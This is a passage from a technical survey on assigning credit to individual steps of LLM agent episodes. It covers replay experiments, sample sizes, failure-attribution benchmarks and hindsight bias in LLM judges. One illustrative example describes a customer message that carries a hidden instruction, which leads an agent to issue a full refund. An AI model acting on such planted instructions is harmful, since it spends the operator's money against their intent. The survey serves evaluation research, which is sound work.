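Under X, tool A works on both machines and B works only on machine 2. Choosing A instead of B makes a difference of 1 on machine 1 and 0 on machine 2, so its average effect is +0.5. Under Y, the differences are 0 and −1, so the average effect is −0.5. The logs are identical in both cases, so a language model that reads them can't use them to tell X from Y, though it might guess correctly from general knowledge of the tools. Trying the other tool on each machine would show which case is true.

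He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, prove a more favourable result for complete logs. If the log contains everything the model read, only sampling noise decides which action the model takes, so each choice works like a small randomised trial. This no longer holds if the program that runs the agent shortens its context and the log doesn't show what was removed. The log also provides no evidence about actions the agent never takes. When He and colleagues replayed ten decision points from three episodes, the agent took the same action every time at five of the points. And since long episodes rarely share a history, an experimenter usually has to generate the comparison runs.

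### Running the experiment

A replay experiment has five steps:

1. Restore the state before the step, including the files and settings as well as the transcript.
2. Substitute the alternative action and execute it.
3. Let the agent continue from there many times.
4. Restore the state again and do the same with the original action.
5. Report the difference in average outcome, with an interval that shows its uncertainty.

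He and colleagues reset the code to its original version before each run and fixed details such as the time zone and the width of the terminal. They resumed every run with the same prompt, because any difference between prompts would be a second intervention. To check the restoration, they re-executed 100 actions three times each and got identical output every time. They always actually ran the alternative action, since an invented tool result would test a different observation instead of a different action.

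The fourth step is needed even though the recorded episode already shows what happened after the original action, because a single outcome includes luck. Compared with the agent's usual 0.3, the repair would get +0.7 if the recorded episode succeeded and −0.3 in the one case in ten where it failed. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Luck, Different Choice* that more runs of the alternative can't remove this error. The *ReplayRCA* method, described in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), therefore pairs each changed action with a placebo, in which the original action runs again after the same restoration.

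*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of system by how fully they can be restored for a replay. Some record and restore everything relevant. Others draw some random part afresh, which adds noise but no bias if the draw comes from the right distribution. The rest have hidden state, such as a web page that has changed since the recorded run, which removes any guarantee.

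Some debugging tools use replay to answer an easier question, which is whether a failed run can be rescued from a suspected step. *DoVer* (2025) edits the step that a language model identifies as the likely mistake, runs the agent on from there, and checks whether the outcome improves. In one setting, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of failures, reruns the system from up to three suspected steps with guidance on avoiding the suspected mistake. A rescued run shows that the failure was still avoidable at that point, but not that the step caused it, because good advice at a harmless step can also rescue a run. A rerun can also succeed by luck. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time from the state before the suspected step, about 30% of reruns will succeed without any edit.

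### How many continuations a small effect requires

Suppose the original action gives a 0.55 chance of success and the alternative 0.45. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference with an ordinary 5% significance test, the experimenter needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.1² ≈ 390

continuations of each action, or 780 in total. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.8, outcomes vary less and about 200 of each are enough. With only eight of each, the difference has to be roughly 0.7 before the test will usually find it.

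In the SWE-bench set-up with 131,000 tokens per episode, a continuation from the middle takes about 65,000 tokens, so testing one turn there for an effect of 0.1 would take about 50 million tokens.

Each continuation requires more computation in longer episodes, but the estimates don't necessarily get noisier. Chen and colleagues derive the variance of their replay credits, which depends on the number of continuations at a decision and how much their outcomes vary, not on the number of agents. With four alternatives, four continuations of each and a 0.5 chance of success, the typical error is 0.29. Across six team workflows with 2 to 10 decisions, the measured variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted variance.

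Surio and colleagues' method, *TWICE*, reduces the number of runs by using the same random numbers in both branches. It chooses each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the candidate with the highest total. Branches normally draw new numbers, but *TWICE* reuses those from the recorded run at every turn after the changed decision. If the change makes little difference, the two runs tend to continue identically and end with the same result.

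In the best case, the better action never does worse than the other when both runs use the same random numbers. If the effect is 0.1, the outcomes then differ in 10% of pairs, always in favour of the better action, and 29 pairs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference. With independent runs, it takes about 140 pairs to get the sign right 95% of the time. In experiments with question-answering agents, sharing the random numbers reduced the share of credits with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%.

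The estimate stays unbiased even if the two runs diverge, though it becomes less precise. But the method requires control over how the model samples its tokens, which many commercial services don't offer. It also requires tools that always return the same result for the same input, which is easier to achieve with a fixed collection of Wikipedia pages than with a live website.

### When the same run gives a different result

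Fixing the random numbers doesn't guarantee that a run will repeat exactly. Computers round their arithmetic, and the rounding errors in a language model depend on which other requests the server is processing. They also differ between reading a text all at once and writing it token by token. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the runs diverge.

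Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured this noise on school mathematics problems, at tokens where the model had almost chosen a different one. Each token's credit was the success rate of a few continuations (usually four) from that token, minus the success rate of continuations from the runner-up. All passes used the same random seeds.

An identical second pass changed the sign of the credit in 9% to 23% of eligible cases, counting changes to or from zero. This rose to 34% to 49% when the model processed the text again instead of resuming from its stored internal state. Most of these changes involved zero, and credit switched between positive and negative in at most 6.2% of cases. All the disagreements disappeared when Matteson ran the test with software that performs the arithmetic in the same order whatever else the server is doing.

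The errors showed no detectable bias, so they matter little for averages over many tokens, but they matter more for picking out individual critical tokens. For tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction, the overlap between the original selection and the one after rereading ranged from 0.34 to 0.90, where 1 means the same set. The overlap between identical passes ranged from 0.63 to 0.96. These figures come from single tokens in one-turn problems, so the rates for an agent's turns could be quite different.

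Chen and colleagues call their replay credits exact, while Matteson objects that rereading a text doesn't restore the model's exact state. They disagree mostly about the word "exact". Chen and colleagues mean that the credits are right on average, apart from sampling error, which is consistent with Matteson's results. A single credit estimated from four continuations can still easily be wrong.

### Causal Agent Replay

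Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents an open-source tool for finding the step behind an agent's failure. It can make five kinds of change at a step:

- draw the action again from the agent's own policy
- force a particular action
- replace the result a tool returned
- edit the history the agent reads
- switch to another model from that step onwards

The tool's single-step analysis uses the first of these. It keeps the earlier steps as recorded, redraws the chosen step, and lets the agent continue from there several times. It then reports how much the failure rate changed, with a confidence interval.

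Redrawing a step also gives the agent another chance at every later step. Suppose a coding agent opens the right file, makes a bad edit, ignores a failing test and submits, so the episode fails.

| Turn | Success rate after redrawing this turn | Change in value at this turn |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the right file | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Makes a bad edit | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Ignores a failing test | 0.3 | −0.2 |
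| Submits | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Resampling the step that opened the right file rescues 40% of the runs, even though that step was good, because the agent may then avoid the bad edit. Shah recognises this problem and proposes a point-of-commitment rule. Under this rule, blame goes to the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, because after that step a new decision no longer rescues the run.

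In one of Shah's examples, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The rule picks out the decision, after which the refund follows almost automatically.

However, the turn this rule selects depends on the number of continuations. With eight per turn, the coding agent's success rate of 0.1 at submission usually can't be distinguished from zero, so the rule selects the bad edit or the ignored test. With a hundred, it selects the submission. It is useful to know the last turn at which a run could be rescued, but that may not be the turn where the most value was lost. Subtracting each success rate in the table from the next gives the changes in value, and the largest drop is at the bad edit.

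For failures that require several mistakes together, the tool estimates Shapley values. It tests each combination of steps by keeping the recorded actions at those steps and having the agent redraw the actions at the others. The tool samples random orders of the steps and pairs each order with its reverse to reduce noise. It runs new simulations every time a combination comes up, because reusing an earlier estimate would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

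Shah tested both analyses on small artificial models with known causes. In a three-step model where the middle step decided the outcome, the single-step analysis correctly identified that step. Another model failed only if two steps both went wrong. Judging from the reported figures, each went wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, so redrawing both reduced the failure rate from 1 to 0.09. The two steps should therefore share a credit of 0.91, or 0.455 each, and the tool's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. Redrawing one step at a time would give 0.91 to the earlier step and 0.70 to the later one, which add up to 1.61 instead of 0.91.

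These tests show that the calculations work when the model is simple and replay is perfect. Shah didn't test the software on real agent failures with known causes, and it doesn't cover tools with lasting side effects.

### Looking for step effects in coding agents

He and colleagues applied replay to a real coding agent running on GPT-5.5. They collected 499 episodes in which the agent had to find the files that needed changing to fix a software bug. It found all of them in 94% of episodes. For the replay experiment, they scored the agent by the share of the right files it found, because a pass-or-fail score would rarely have changed.

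The researchers chose five points in each of 38 tasks, 190 in all, and ran eight continuations from each point. Where the agent's next action varied between replays, they measured the change in average outcome from one point to the next, but where the agent always took the same action, they substituted a different one. Because the points were several steps apart, most of the results apply to stretches of an episode rather than single steps.

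Only 5.3% of the 190 effects were significant at the usual 5% level, about what chance alone would produce. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In about half the stretches, all the continuations ended with the same score.

Eight continuations from each of 190 points make 1,520, but the paper reports 1,901. The other 381 may be the runs with substituted actions, though this isn't stated. The paper also gives the size of this sample as 38 episodes in one place and 70 in another. A positive number means that the step helped where the agent's actions varied, but that the alternative was better where the researchers substituted an action. This inconsistency doesn't affect which results are significant, but it would mix up helpful and harmful steps in a ranking.

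He and colleagues conclude that replay can't feasibly locate the important steps. Their data support this for eight continuations. The average variance between continuations was 0.034, so comparing eight with eight would usually detect only differences of about 0.26 or more in the share of files found, even without the correction. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 53 continuations on each side. There is also little credit to find when an agent nearly always succeeds, because the changes in value over an episode add up to the outcome minus the expected outcome at the start.

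The researchers also argue that more replays probably wouldn't help much. They found that the task explained 64% of the variation between continuations, compared with 20% expected by chance, while the position of the step and the type of tool explained almost none. But a step can raise the average outcome without changing how much outcomes vary, so this finding doesn't rule out step effects that a larger experiment could measure.

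Running time remains a serious obstacle. The 1,901 continuations took 12.7 hours, or about 150 an hour. At that rate, the 780 runs needed to detect a change of 0.1 in a pass-or-fail outcome would take more than five hours for a single step.

### Comparing a method's credit with replay

Very few researchers have compared a method's credit with replay results. Several methods have passed tests on small tasks, such as SkillLuck and Align-RUDDER's key-and-chest world, where the task's design determines the correct credit. For language agents, the clearest comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, who studied a team in which one agent writes a plan and another uses it to solve a mathematics problem.

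Their method, *C3*, replaces a message with others that the same agent might have written and continues the team's run from there. Zhang's survey lists it among methods that remove a turn, but *C3*'s researchers argue against removal. They ranked alternative messages by their average result over 16 continuations and used that ranking as the reference. They compared it with *C3*'s ranking from four separate continuations and with the ranking of a critic, a network trained on the same runs to predict a message's value.

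| Compared with the 16-continuation reference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| A second reference of the same kind | 0.73 |
| C3 with four continuations | 0.69 |
| Trained critic | 0.29 |

*C3*'s result shows, unsurprisingly, that a small replay experiment agrees with a larger one. The critic's score is more informative about methods that predict credit. The critic learned something about which messages were better, but its ranking was much further from the reference than *C3*'s. This result comes from one critic in a two-agent team and may not apply to a progress estimator or a hindsight judge that reads 50 turns.

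He and colleagues also compared a language-model judge's choice of step with their replay results. The two disagreed in 97% of episodes, but the researchers withdrew this as evidence against the judge because the replay estimates were so noisy that almost any judge would have disagreed with them.

A fair test of a credit method may need fewer runs than these problems suggest, because it doesn't have to measure each step precisely. Suppose an experimenter replays 190 steps from different episodes, half with high credit and half with low credit, and runs eight continuations of the original action and eight of the alternative for each step. If the chance of success is 0.5, the estimate for a single step has a typical error of 0.25, but the difference between the two groups' averages has an error of only about 0.04, plus whatever comes from real variation between steps. About 3,000 continuations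 could therefore be enough to detect an average difference of around 0.1 between the groups. This would show whether steps with high credit tend to matter more, but not which individual credits were right.

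## Indirect tests: marked errors, human labels and training gains

Even a replay experiment that only compares two groups of steps needs about 3,000 continuations, so most researchers check credit in less demanding ways. Some compare it with errors people have marked in failed episodes. Others plant an error and see whether a method finds it. The most common check is to train an agent on the credit and measure whether it succeeds more often.

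### Errors that people have marked

*Who&When* (2025) is a benchmark of failed runs by teams of language-model agents, in which people marked the decisive error. A method is given a run and predicts which step contains that error. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) restate the benchmark's definition in *ReCast*. An action is a decisive error if the run succeeds when that action is replaced with a correct one, with everything before it kept as recorded and the system continuing from there. When several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the root cause.

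The definition describes a replay, but an annotator working from a log has to imagine the corrected run. The definition also ignores luck. In the failed coding episode from the previous section, the bad edit is the natural step to mark. But a single rerun from each step would often lead to marking the harmless first turn instead, because a fresh start there succeeds 40% of the time. Annotators avoid this by looking for a step that seems wrong, so the label depends partly on what they consider a mistake.

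Choosing the earliest step is also a convention. Shah's point-of-commitment rule picks a late step, and measuring changes in value spreads the loss over several turns, so a method that is right by one of these standards can score zero by another.

Marked errors also test only part of what a credit method produces, because they don't show how much harm an error did or which turns helped. A successful run has no decisive error by definition, so such a benchmark could never include the bad edit that the coding agent later repaired. Yet in *TRIAGE*'s comparison with hand labels, judges had the most trouble with harmful turns in successful episodes.

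ReCast has some of the best results of 2026. It passes the whole run through a frozen language model and trains a smaller network on the model's internal states to give the root-cause step the highest score. Jin and colleagues trained it on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs of their own and tested it on four other benchmarks. They report that on all four, it identified the marked step more often than any other method they compared. Its lead over the next-best method was 5.65 percentage points on one part of Who&When and 9.19 on the other.

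Testing on other benchmarks guards against reliance on patterns specific to one dataset. But ReCast learns to recognize steps marked as errors and does not estimate what would have happened without them. Its accuracy could come from modeling how the run unfolded or from detecting signs that tend to accompany errors.

### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers who plant an error themselves know where it is without asking anyone to label it. According to Jin and colleagues, AgenTracer gets its labelled failures from counterfactual replay and injected faults. Its developers then used reinforcement learning to train a model, AgenTracer-8B, to find the errors.

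Who&When Pro (2026) plants errors on a larger scale. At one step of a run, it adds an instruction to the agent's prompt that produces an error, then lets the run continue. The benchmark has 6,257 text episodes from eight agent systems and 916 episodes from two systems that analyse video.

When researchers plant an error in an agent's run, they know where it is, but they can conclude that it caused the failure only if the same run would have succeeded without it. A planted error also comes from an instruction rather than the agent's own confusion, so it may read differently from a natural mistake.

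### Finding the planted error from its wording

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested how much of the answer a method can get from wording alone. They trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression on word frequencies, to score each step without access to the task or the other steps. Its answer was the step with the highest score. They tested the classifier on tasks outside its training data.

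The classifier found the planted error in all 311 episodes from ALFAgent, a system that plays text-based household games. GPT-4.1, which read the full episodes, found 58.8% of these errors. For smolagents, another of the eight systems, the classifier found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 episodes using only the agent's written reasoning.

In one of these episodes, the agent declares that a book is ready to be placed, although it noted in an earlier step that the book was not there. A reader who sees only the later step can't tell that the claim is false. The classifier's score uses nothing from the earlier step, but the classifier still picks the right step. A perfect score on this benchmark therefore requires no information about how one step led to another.

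The words with the most weight were ordinary ones such as "already", "so" and "now". Deleting phrases that recur in the planted errors, such as "repetitive loop", lowered accuracy only to 98.4%, but removing the agent's reasoning lowered it to 21.2%. Xu and Gao can't tell whether the reasoning contains traces of the planted instruction or plainly states the mistake. Either way, the task is easier than finding an error that looked sensible when the agent made it.

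ALFAgent has a second clue to the error's location. The steps after the planted error contain no written reasoning, so the last step with reasoning is the error in 310 of 311 episodes. Xu and Gao trained two language models on the benchmark's labels, twice each, and all four resulting judges scored at least 99.7%. They then filled the empty reasoning fields with plausible text and left the error where it was. The judges with 1.5 billion parameters lost 98 and 99 points, and those with 8 billion lost 36 and 31. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost 4 and 9 points.

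A trainer who chose a hindsight judge by its original score would pick one of the four that learned this shortcut. That judge would often penalise turns that were not at fault in episodes where the agent explains itself to the end.

AFTraj, another benchmark, mixes planted errors with failures that agents produced on their own. Each method processes an episode turn by turn and must identify the turn where the episode went wrong. The table shows accuracy in percent on 108 planted and 55 natural failures. The linear probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal states as input.

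| Method | Planted | Natural | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, current turn only | 65.7 | 20.0 | 50.3 |
| Linear probe | 77.8 | 30.9 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9 | 54.5 | 60.7 |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall, but only because about two thirds of the failures were planted. GPT-4.1 is far better on natural failures, the kind that occur in training. Some of this gap may come from the type of task, since every coding failure was planted. Among the 68 agent tasks, the classifier's advantage on planted errors fell from 46 points to 12.5, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

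Natural failures also have giveaways. On a larger set of 320 natural failures from AFTraj, a classifier given each turn's role, position, length and format markers, but none of the agent's reasoning, picked the right turn 63.1% of the time.

Even cruder rules can do well. On Who&When Pro's video episodes, always blaming the last step gave an average accuracy of 63.3%, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1. On Aegis, where the task is to name all the faulty agents in a team, blaming everyone scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set of agents counted, blaming everyone scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. A lenient measure can therefore give similar scores to a method that locates faults and one that blames everyone.

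### FAULT: agreement with another model

Researchers who train agents rarely have marked errors for their own episodes, so they may ask another model to supply them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, did this to test a method in which the agent diagnoses its own mistakes. (This is not the Zhu behind GraphHCA.)

Before reinforcement learning, GPT-5.6 Sol reads sample episodes and lists the errors, each with its type, its step and an exact quotation. The agent's model learns to write the same kind of list. During reinforcement learning, the agent, knowing the result, lists the errors in each finished episode, and a program discards any error whose quotation does not appear in the cited step.

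FAULT then sets a price for each type of error. A regression compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, and the types most strongly associated with failure get the highest prices. The episode's total penalty P goes to the diagnosed steps in proportion to their prices:

δₜ = P · hₜ / Σ h,

where hₜ is the summed price of the errors at step t. Suppose the failed coding episode has a total penalty of 0.3, a bad edit has a price of 1 and ignoring a failing test has a price of 0.5. The edit is then penalised by 0.2 and the ignored test by 0.1, and the other two turns are left alone.

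These scores measure association, not causation. An agent may search the same cupboard repeatedly after an earlier mistake has already decided the result, and the searching can still get a high score.

To check where the penalties fell, the researchers gave 300 failed household episodes from training to a separate judge, Qwen3.8-Max. The judge received the actions and the environment's replies, but not the penalties, and marked the earliest step whose correction would most likely have turned failure into success. The researchers then ranked each episode's steps from largest penalty to smallest. An episode's score is 1 divided by the rank of the judge's step or a neighbouring one, whichever ranks higher, so it is 1 for the largest penalty and 0.5 for the second largest. The average of these scores is called the mean reciprocal rank.

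FAULT scored 0.494, compared with 0.266 for a random ranking. GiGPO scored 0.303 on its own 300 episodes. FAULT's largest penalty fell exactly on the judge's step in 82 of 300 episodes. Every episode had 30 steps, so choosing a step at random would match the judge's in about 10 episodes.

The penalties clearly fall on the steps the judge chose more often than chance would predict, but this is weak evidence that those steps caused the failures. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that neither people nor replays confirmed the judge's labels. When they had 48 episodes labelled again, the new label was within one step of the old one only 75% of the time. The agent and the judge also read the same transcript and look for visible mistakes, so both can blame a conspicuous but harmless step. Both are Qwen models, which may make shared errors more likely. If the log omits something that affects the outcome,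 as with the two tools on two machines, the judge can't recover it either.

The comparison with GiGPO is also hard to interpret because GiGPO compares attempts that share a state instead of looking for errors. Its largest penalty typically came five steps after the step the judge chose. The penalty could be misplaced, or the later step could be where the agent lost its last good chance. Only replays from both steps would show which.

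Another of the paper's tests doesn't use the judge. It looks at valid actions that produce only the reply "Nothing happens", which a program can find. FAULT gave these steps 3.67 times an even share of the penalty, whereas GRPO and GiGPO gave them about half an even share. This shows that FAULT finds wasted steps, but a wasted step may not be the reason an agent fails the task.

### Why better training results don't settle it

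With a 4-billion-parameter model, FAULT's agents also succeeded more often on ALFWorld, at 91.0% compared with 49.3% for GRPO. But GRPO reached 71.6% when it started from the same model as FAULT, one that had already learned to write diagnoses, so the starting point accounts for 22 points of the 42-point gap. GiGPO reached 80.6% from the same start. On search questions, GRPO (45.7%) and GiGPO (46.5%) both did better from that start than FAULT (43.8%).

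An earlier variant spread the penalty over all the steps and reached only 77.6% on ALFWorld. This is limited evidence that placing the penalty on the right steps helps, because the variant also used a different penalty scale and one of its price updates failed. Another variant, whose main change was to keep the penalty's strength constant during training, did almost as badly, at 79.1%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these runs are not matched controls.

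Credit can improve training for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues count 95% of FAULT's groups of attempts as providing a usable signal, compared with 41% for GRPO. FAULT's share is higher because its penalties can differ even when all the attempts in a group succeed or all of them fail. But a group counts as usable if its scores differ enough, whether or not they are accurate, so random penalties could also make a group count as usable. A teacher model may also give the agent knowledge that an agent trained only on outcomes never receives.

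Two controls can help isolate the effect of where credit is placed. Equal credit keeps each episode's total and divides it evenly among the turns. Shuffled credit keeps the method's numbers but assigns them to random turns of the same episode. The table shows both controls applied to the changes in value from the original coding episode.

| Turn | Method's credit | Equal credit | One possible shuffle |
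|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right file | +0.2 | +0.15 | +0.6 |
| Makes a bad edit | −0.3 | +0.15 | +0.1 |
| Repairs the edit | +0.6 | +0.15 | −0.3 |
| Submits | +0.1 | +0.15 | +0.2 |

Trainers need to compare a method with both shuffled credit and equal credit. Over many shuffles, each turn's credit averages 0.15, so shuffling amounts to equal credit plus noise, here with a standard deviation of 0.32. If a method beats shuffled credit but not equal credit, the reason may be only that noise is harmful. A method that beats only equal credit may benefit from making large updates to a few turns, whichever turns they are.

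Shuffling also removes any pattern that depends on position, so a method that gives later turns more credit could beat the shuffled credits without using the episode's content. Swapping credits between matching turns of episodes with the same outcome and length would preserve that pattern while removing the connection to what the agent did.

A fair comparison also requires equal compute, so if a method uses judge calls or extra continuations, the baseline should get the same amount of compute for additional attempts or training steps. Both should start from the same model, as the FAULT results show.

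### How often papers include these controls

Zhang's survey includes an audit of what 42 papers on credit methods for language models report.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a matched method that uses episode-level credit | 40 |
| Test that removes or changes the credit component | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 |
| Extra cost of the credit method, as a measured number | 21 |
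| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No estimate of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly all the papers include a comparison, but fewer than half report fully equal conditions. Even fewer report repeated training (one of the 15 papers on reasoning and nine of the 27 on agents). The 42 papers are not a random sample, and these counts of what researchers reported don't measure whether the methods work.

The audit has no category for shuffled credit. Its second row is not a substitute, because removing a judge's scores removes their information, their effect on update size and their placement together. An episode-level baseline such as GRPO gives every action in an episode equal credit, but it also lacks whatever a judge or teacher added.

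Two experiments described earlier are close to a shuffle. SPA-RL's estimated shares worked better than random step rewards. In *Self-Credit*, crediting random turns worked less well than crediting the chosen ones, but better than crediting every turn. So some of the method's advantage over crediting every turn may have come from crediting only a few turns, regardless of which ones.

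## Outcome bias and hindsight bias in judges

Shuffling a judge's scores can show whether it matters which actions get the credit, but not why a judge credits the wrong ones. One possible reason is that many hindsight judges know how the episode ended. AgentEvolver's instructions even make the labels depend on the outcome. People also let results affect how they judge decisions, and psychologists distinguish two ways this happens.

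### Two biases in people

Hindsight bias makes a result seem more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff, who described it in 1975, also called it creeping determinism. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, outline the typical experiment. People read about a situation that could end in several ways and estimate the probability of each ending. They then learn what happened and estimate the probabilities again. Biased participants give the actual ending a higher probability than before and the other endings lower ones.

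Outcome bias leads people to rate the same decision lower after a bad result than after a good one. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported it in 1988 in judgements of medical decisions and gambles. In such experiments, participants rate a decision, learn how it turned out and rate it again. The experimenters keep the probabilities of the possible results fixed, and sometimes state them, so the result is the only new information.

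The two biases would distort step credit in different ways. In the successful coding episode, a judge with hindsight bias might put the chance of success before the repair at 0.8 instead of 0.3 because the agent later recovered. The repair would then receive a credit of 0.1 instead of 0.6. A judge with outcome bias might accept that the bad edit cut the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3, but still rate the edit as good because the tests later passed.

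Yang and colleagues (not the Yang who proposed Shapley credit for teams of agents) tested for outcome bias in people's trust in an automated aid. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures and then tried to recognise them in 40 trials, choosing between two pictures each time. In each trial, they picked a picture, received the aid's advice, picked again, learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust in the aid. Because there were only two pictures, the feedback also revealed whether the aid had been right. Even so, trust fell more after wrong advice when the participant's final answer was also wrong. The advice was equally bad either way, but participants chose whether to follow it, and those who did may have trusted the aid more beforehand and so had more trust to lose.

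### When a result is real evidence

A judge is sometimes right to change a rating after learning the result. The judge may know less than the agent did, for example because the file the agent was editing is missing from the log. In that case, the judge can learn something about the decision from the result.

Bayes' rule shows how far the rating should move. Suppose the log shows only that the coding agent edited the file. The edit was equally likely to be the good one, which leaves a 0.9 chance of success, or the bad one, which leaves 0.3. Before learning the result, the judge should rate the edit at the average, 0.6. If the episode succeeds, the probability that it was the good edit becomes

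(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

The rating should then rise to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which also happens to be 0.75. After a failure, the probability of the good edit is 0.125, so the rating should fall to about 0.38.

| What the judge believes beforehand | Rating before | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both edits are equally likely | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| It was almost certainly the bad edit (95%) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
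| It was certainly the bad edit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The more information the judge has about the edit, the less the result should change the rating. In the last row, any change in the rating due to the result is outcome bias. The result should also change the rating little if the choice of edit has little effect on the chance of success. If the two edits left success chances of 0.6 and 0.5, a success should raise the rating from 0.55 by less than half a percentage point.

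Fan and colleagues deliberately use the result as evidence. For WebShop, they tell the decision model that if the purchase matched the instruction, the agent opened the right product and selected the right options. This is sound because an episode on WebShop succeeds only if the agent buys a suitable product with the right options. The log also includes at most 90 characters of each page field, so the model may not be able to check the match itself. A failed purchase is less informative because it shows only that something was wrong with the product, the options or the price, and they ask the model to work out which.

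### An early test on language models

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, with 1,000 tests per bias. Each test used two nearly identical prompts about a manager's decision, with a difference meant to trigger the bias. The model answered each prompt on a scale, and a formula turned the two answers into a score between −1 and 1, where 0 means no bias.

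The average score for hindsight bias was 0.33, compared with 0.01 for random answers. Under the scoring formula used in most of the tests, answers of 60% and 40% would give 0.33. The scores ranged from 0.12 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Llama 3.2 1B failed to choose an answer in a third of all the tests, so its low score doesn't show good judgement. Size didn't help much within the Llama 3.1 family, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.36 and the 405-billion-parameter model scored 0.32.

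These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current judges. The tests also used short business scenarios instead of agent transcripts, and the 30 biases did not include outcome bias.

### Why later turns can mislead

A hindsight judge usually sees the result and everything the agent did after the turn in question. He et al. argue that this distorts causal judgement even if the judge has no psychological bias. In their replay study, they argued that a complete log up to a turn allows a fair comparison of the actions the agent might take next. The comparison is no longer fair if it also includes later turns, because the action taken at that turn helped to cause them.

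Later turns can hide the harm an action did. Suppose a judge compares the bad edit with the good one, but only in episodes where the code later reached a state with a 0.9 chance of success. The good edit puts the code in such a state immediately, while the bad edit leads there only if the agent repairs the damage. The two edits look equally good in this comparison because it leaves out every episode in which the agent never recovered from the bad edit.

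Later turns can also make an action seem connected to the outcome when it isn't. Suppose half the agent's edits are tidy, tidiness has no effect on success, and half the tasks are hard. The agent runs the tests a second time if the edit is untidy or the task is hard.

| Edit | Task | Second test run | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | Easy | No | 0.9 |
| Tidy | Hard | Yes | 0.3 |
| Untidy | Easy | Yes | 0.9 |
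| Untidy | Hard | Yes | 0.3 |

Over all episodes, tidy and untidy edits both succeed 60% of the time. Among episodes with a second test run, tidy edits succeed 30% of the time and untidy ones 60%. This gap appears because tidy edits are followed by a second test run only when the task is hard, so looking at these episodes alone makes untidiness seem helpful. Statisticians call this collider bias, because two causes (the untidy edit and the hard task) meet in one effect (the second test run).

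A judge reading a single transcript doesn't calculate such averages, so the argument shows only that later turns can mislead a judge. It doesn't establish that they do, or in which direction the judge would err. He and colleagues predicted that judges would shift blame towards later steps, and tested this directly.

### The same judge with and without the later steps

GPT-5.5 judged 70 of the file-finding episodes from the replay study twice, with the same instructions each time. In one judgment, it received the whole episode and the result. In the other, it received only the first 60% of the steps, without the result.

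On a scale from 0 at the start of an episode to 1 at the end, the judge singled out a step at 0.21 on average with the partial log and 0.75 with the full log. The shift of 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.61) is about 11 steps in a 20-step episode. The judge's choice moved later in 59 episodes, stayed the same in 10 and moved earlier in one.

He and colleagues repeated the test with two other judges on 23 of the episodes.

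| Judge | Average shift on the 23 episodes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.40 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Qwen3-coder-plus | 0.39 | 0.25 to 0.55 |

Part of the shift comes from the design, because a judge can't choose a step it doesn't see and the partial log ends at 0.6. A judge that chose at random would average 0.3 with the partial log and 0.5 with the full one, a shift of 0.2. He and colleagues had dropped an earlier design because it cut the log just before the step that their replay estimate had picked out, which would have produced a shift even if later steps had no influence. Cutting every log at 60% makes the cut independent of the estimate, but it still limits what the judge can choose. All three judges had the same limit, so their agreement doesn't remove the problem.

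The limit probably doesn't explain the whole shift. The judge's average choice lay 36% of the way through the partial log and 75% of the way through the full one, while a random judge would average 50% in both. The remaining shift could come from the later steps, the result, or both, because the experiment hid them together. Testing the full log without the result, and the partial log with it, would separate the two effects.

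It is also unclear which verdicts were better, because the replay estimates were too noisy to show whether the decisive step really was in the last 40% of some episodes. Only 19 of the 70 episodes failed, so most verdicts were about runs with no failure to explain.

The full-log judge did clearly prefer steps that opened or revealed one of the right files. It chose such a step in 90% of episodes, although they made up only 41% of all steps. Among these, it tended to choose late ones. Always picking the last such step matched the judge's exact choice in 24% of episodes, compared with 5% for a random choice. He and colleagues conclude that the judge selects for relevance, which it can detect in the text, and that relevance is not the same as causal contribution. Even this finding depends on the judge, since Qwen3.6-plus showed no significant preference for these steps on the 23 shared episodes.

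### A judge that knew the result and mostly scored the step

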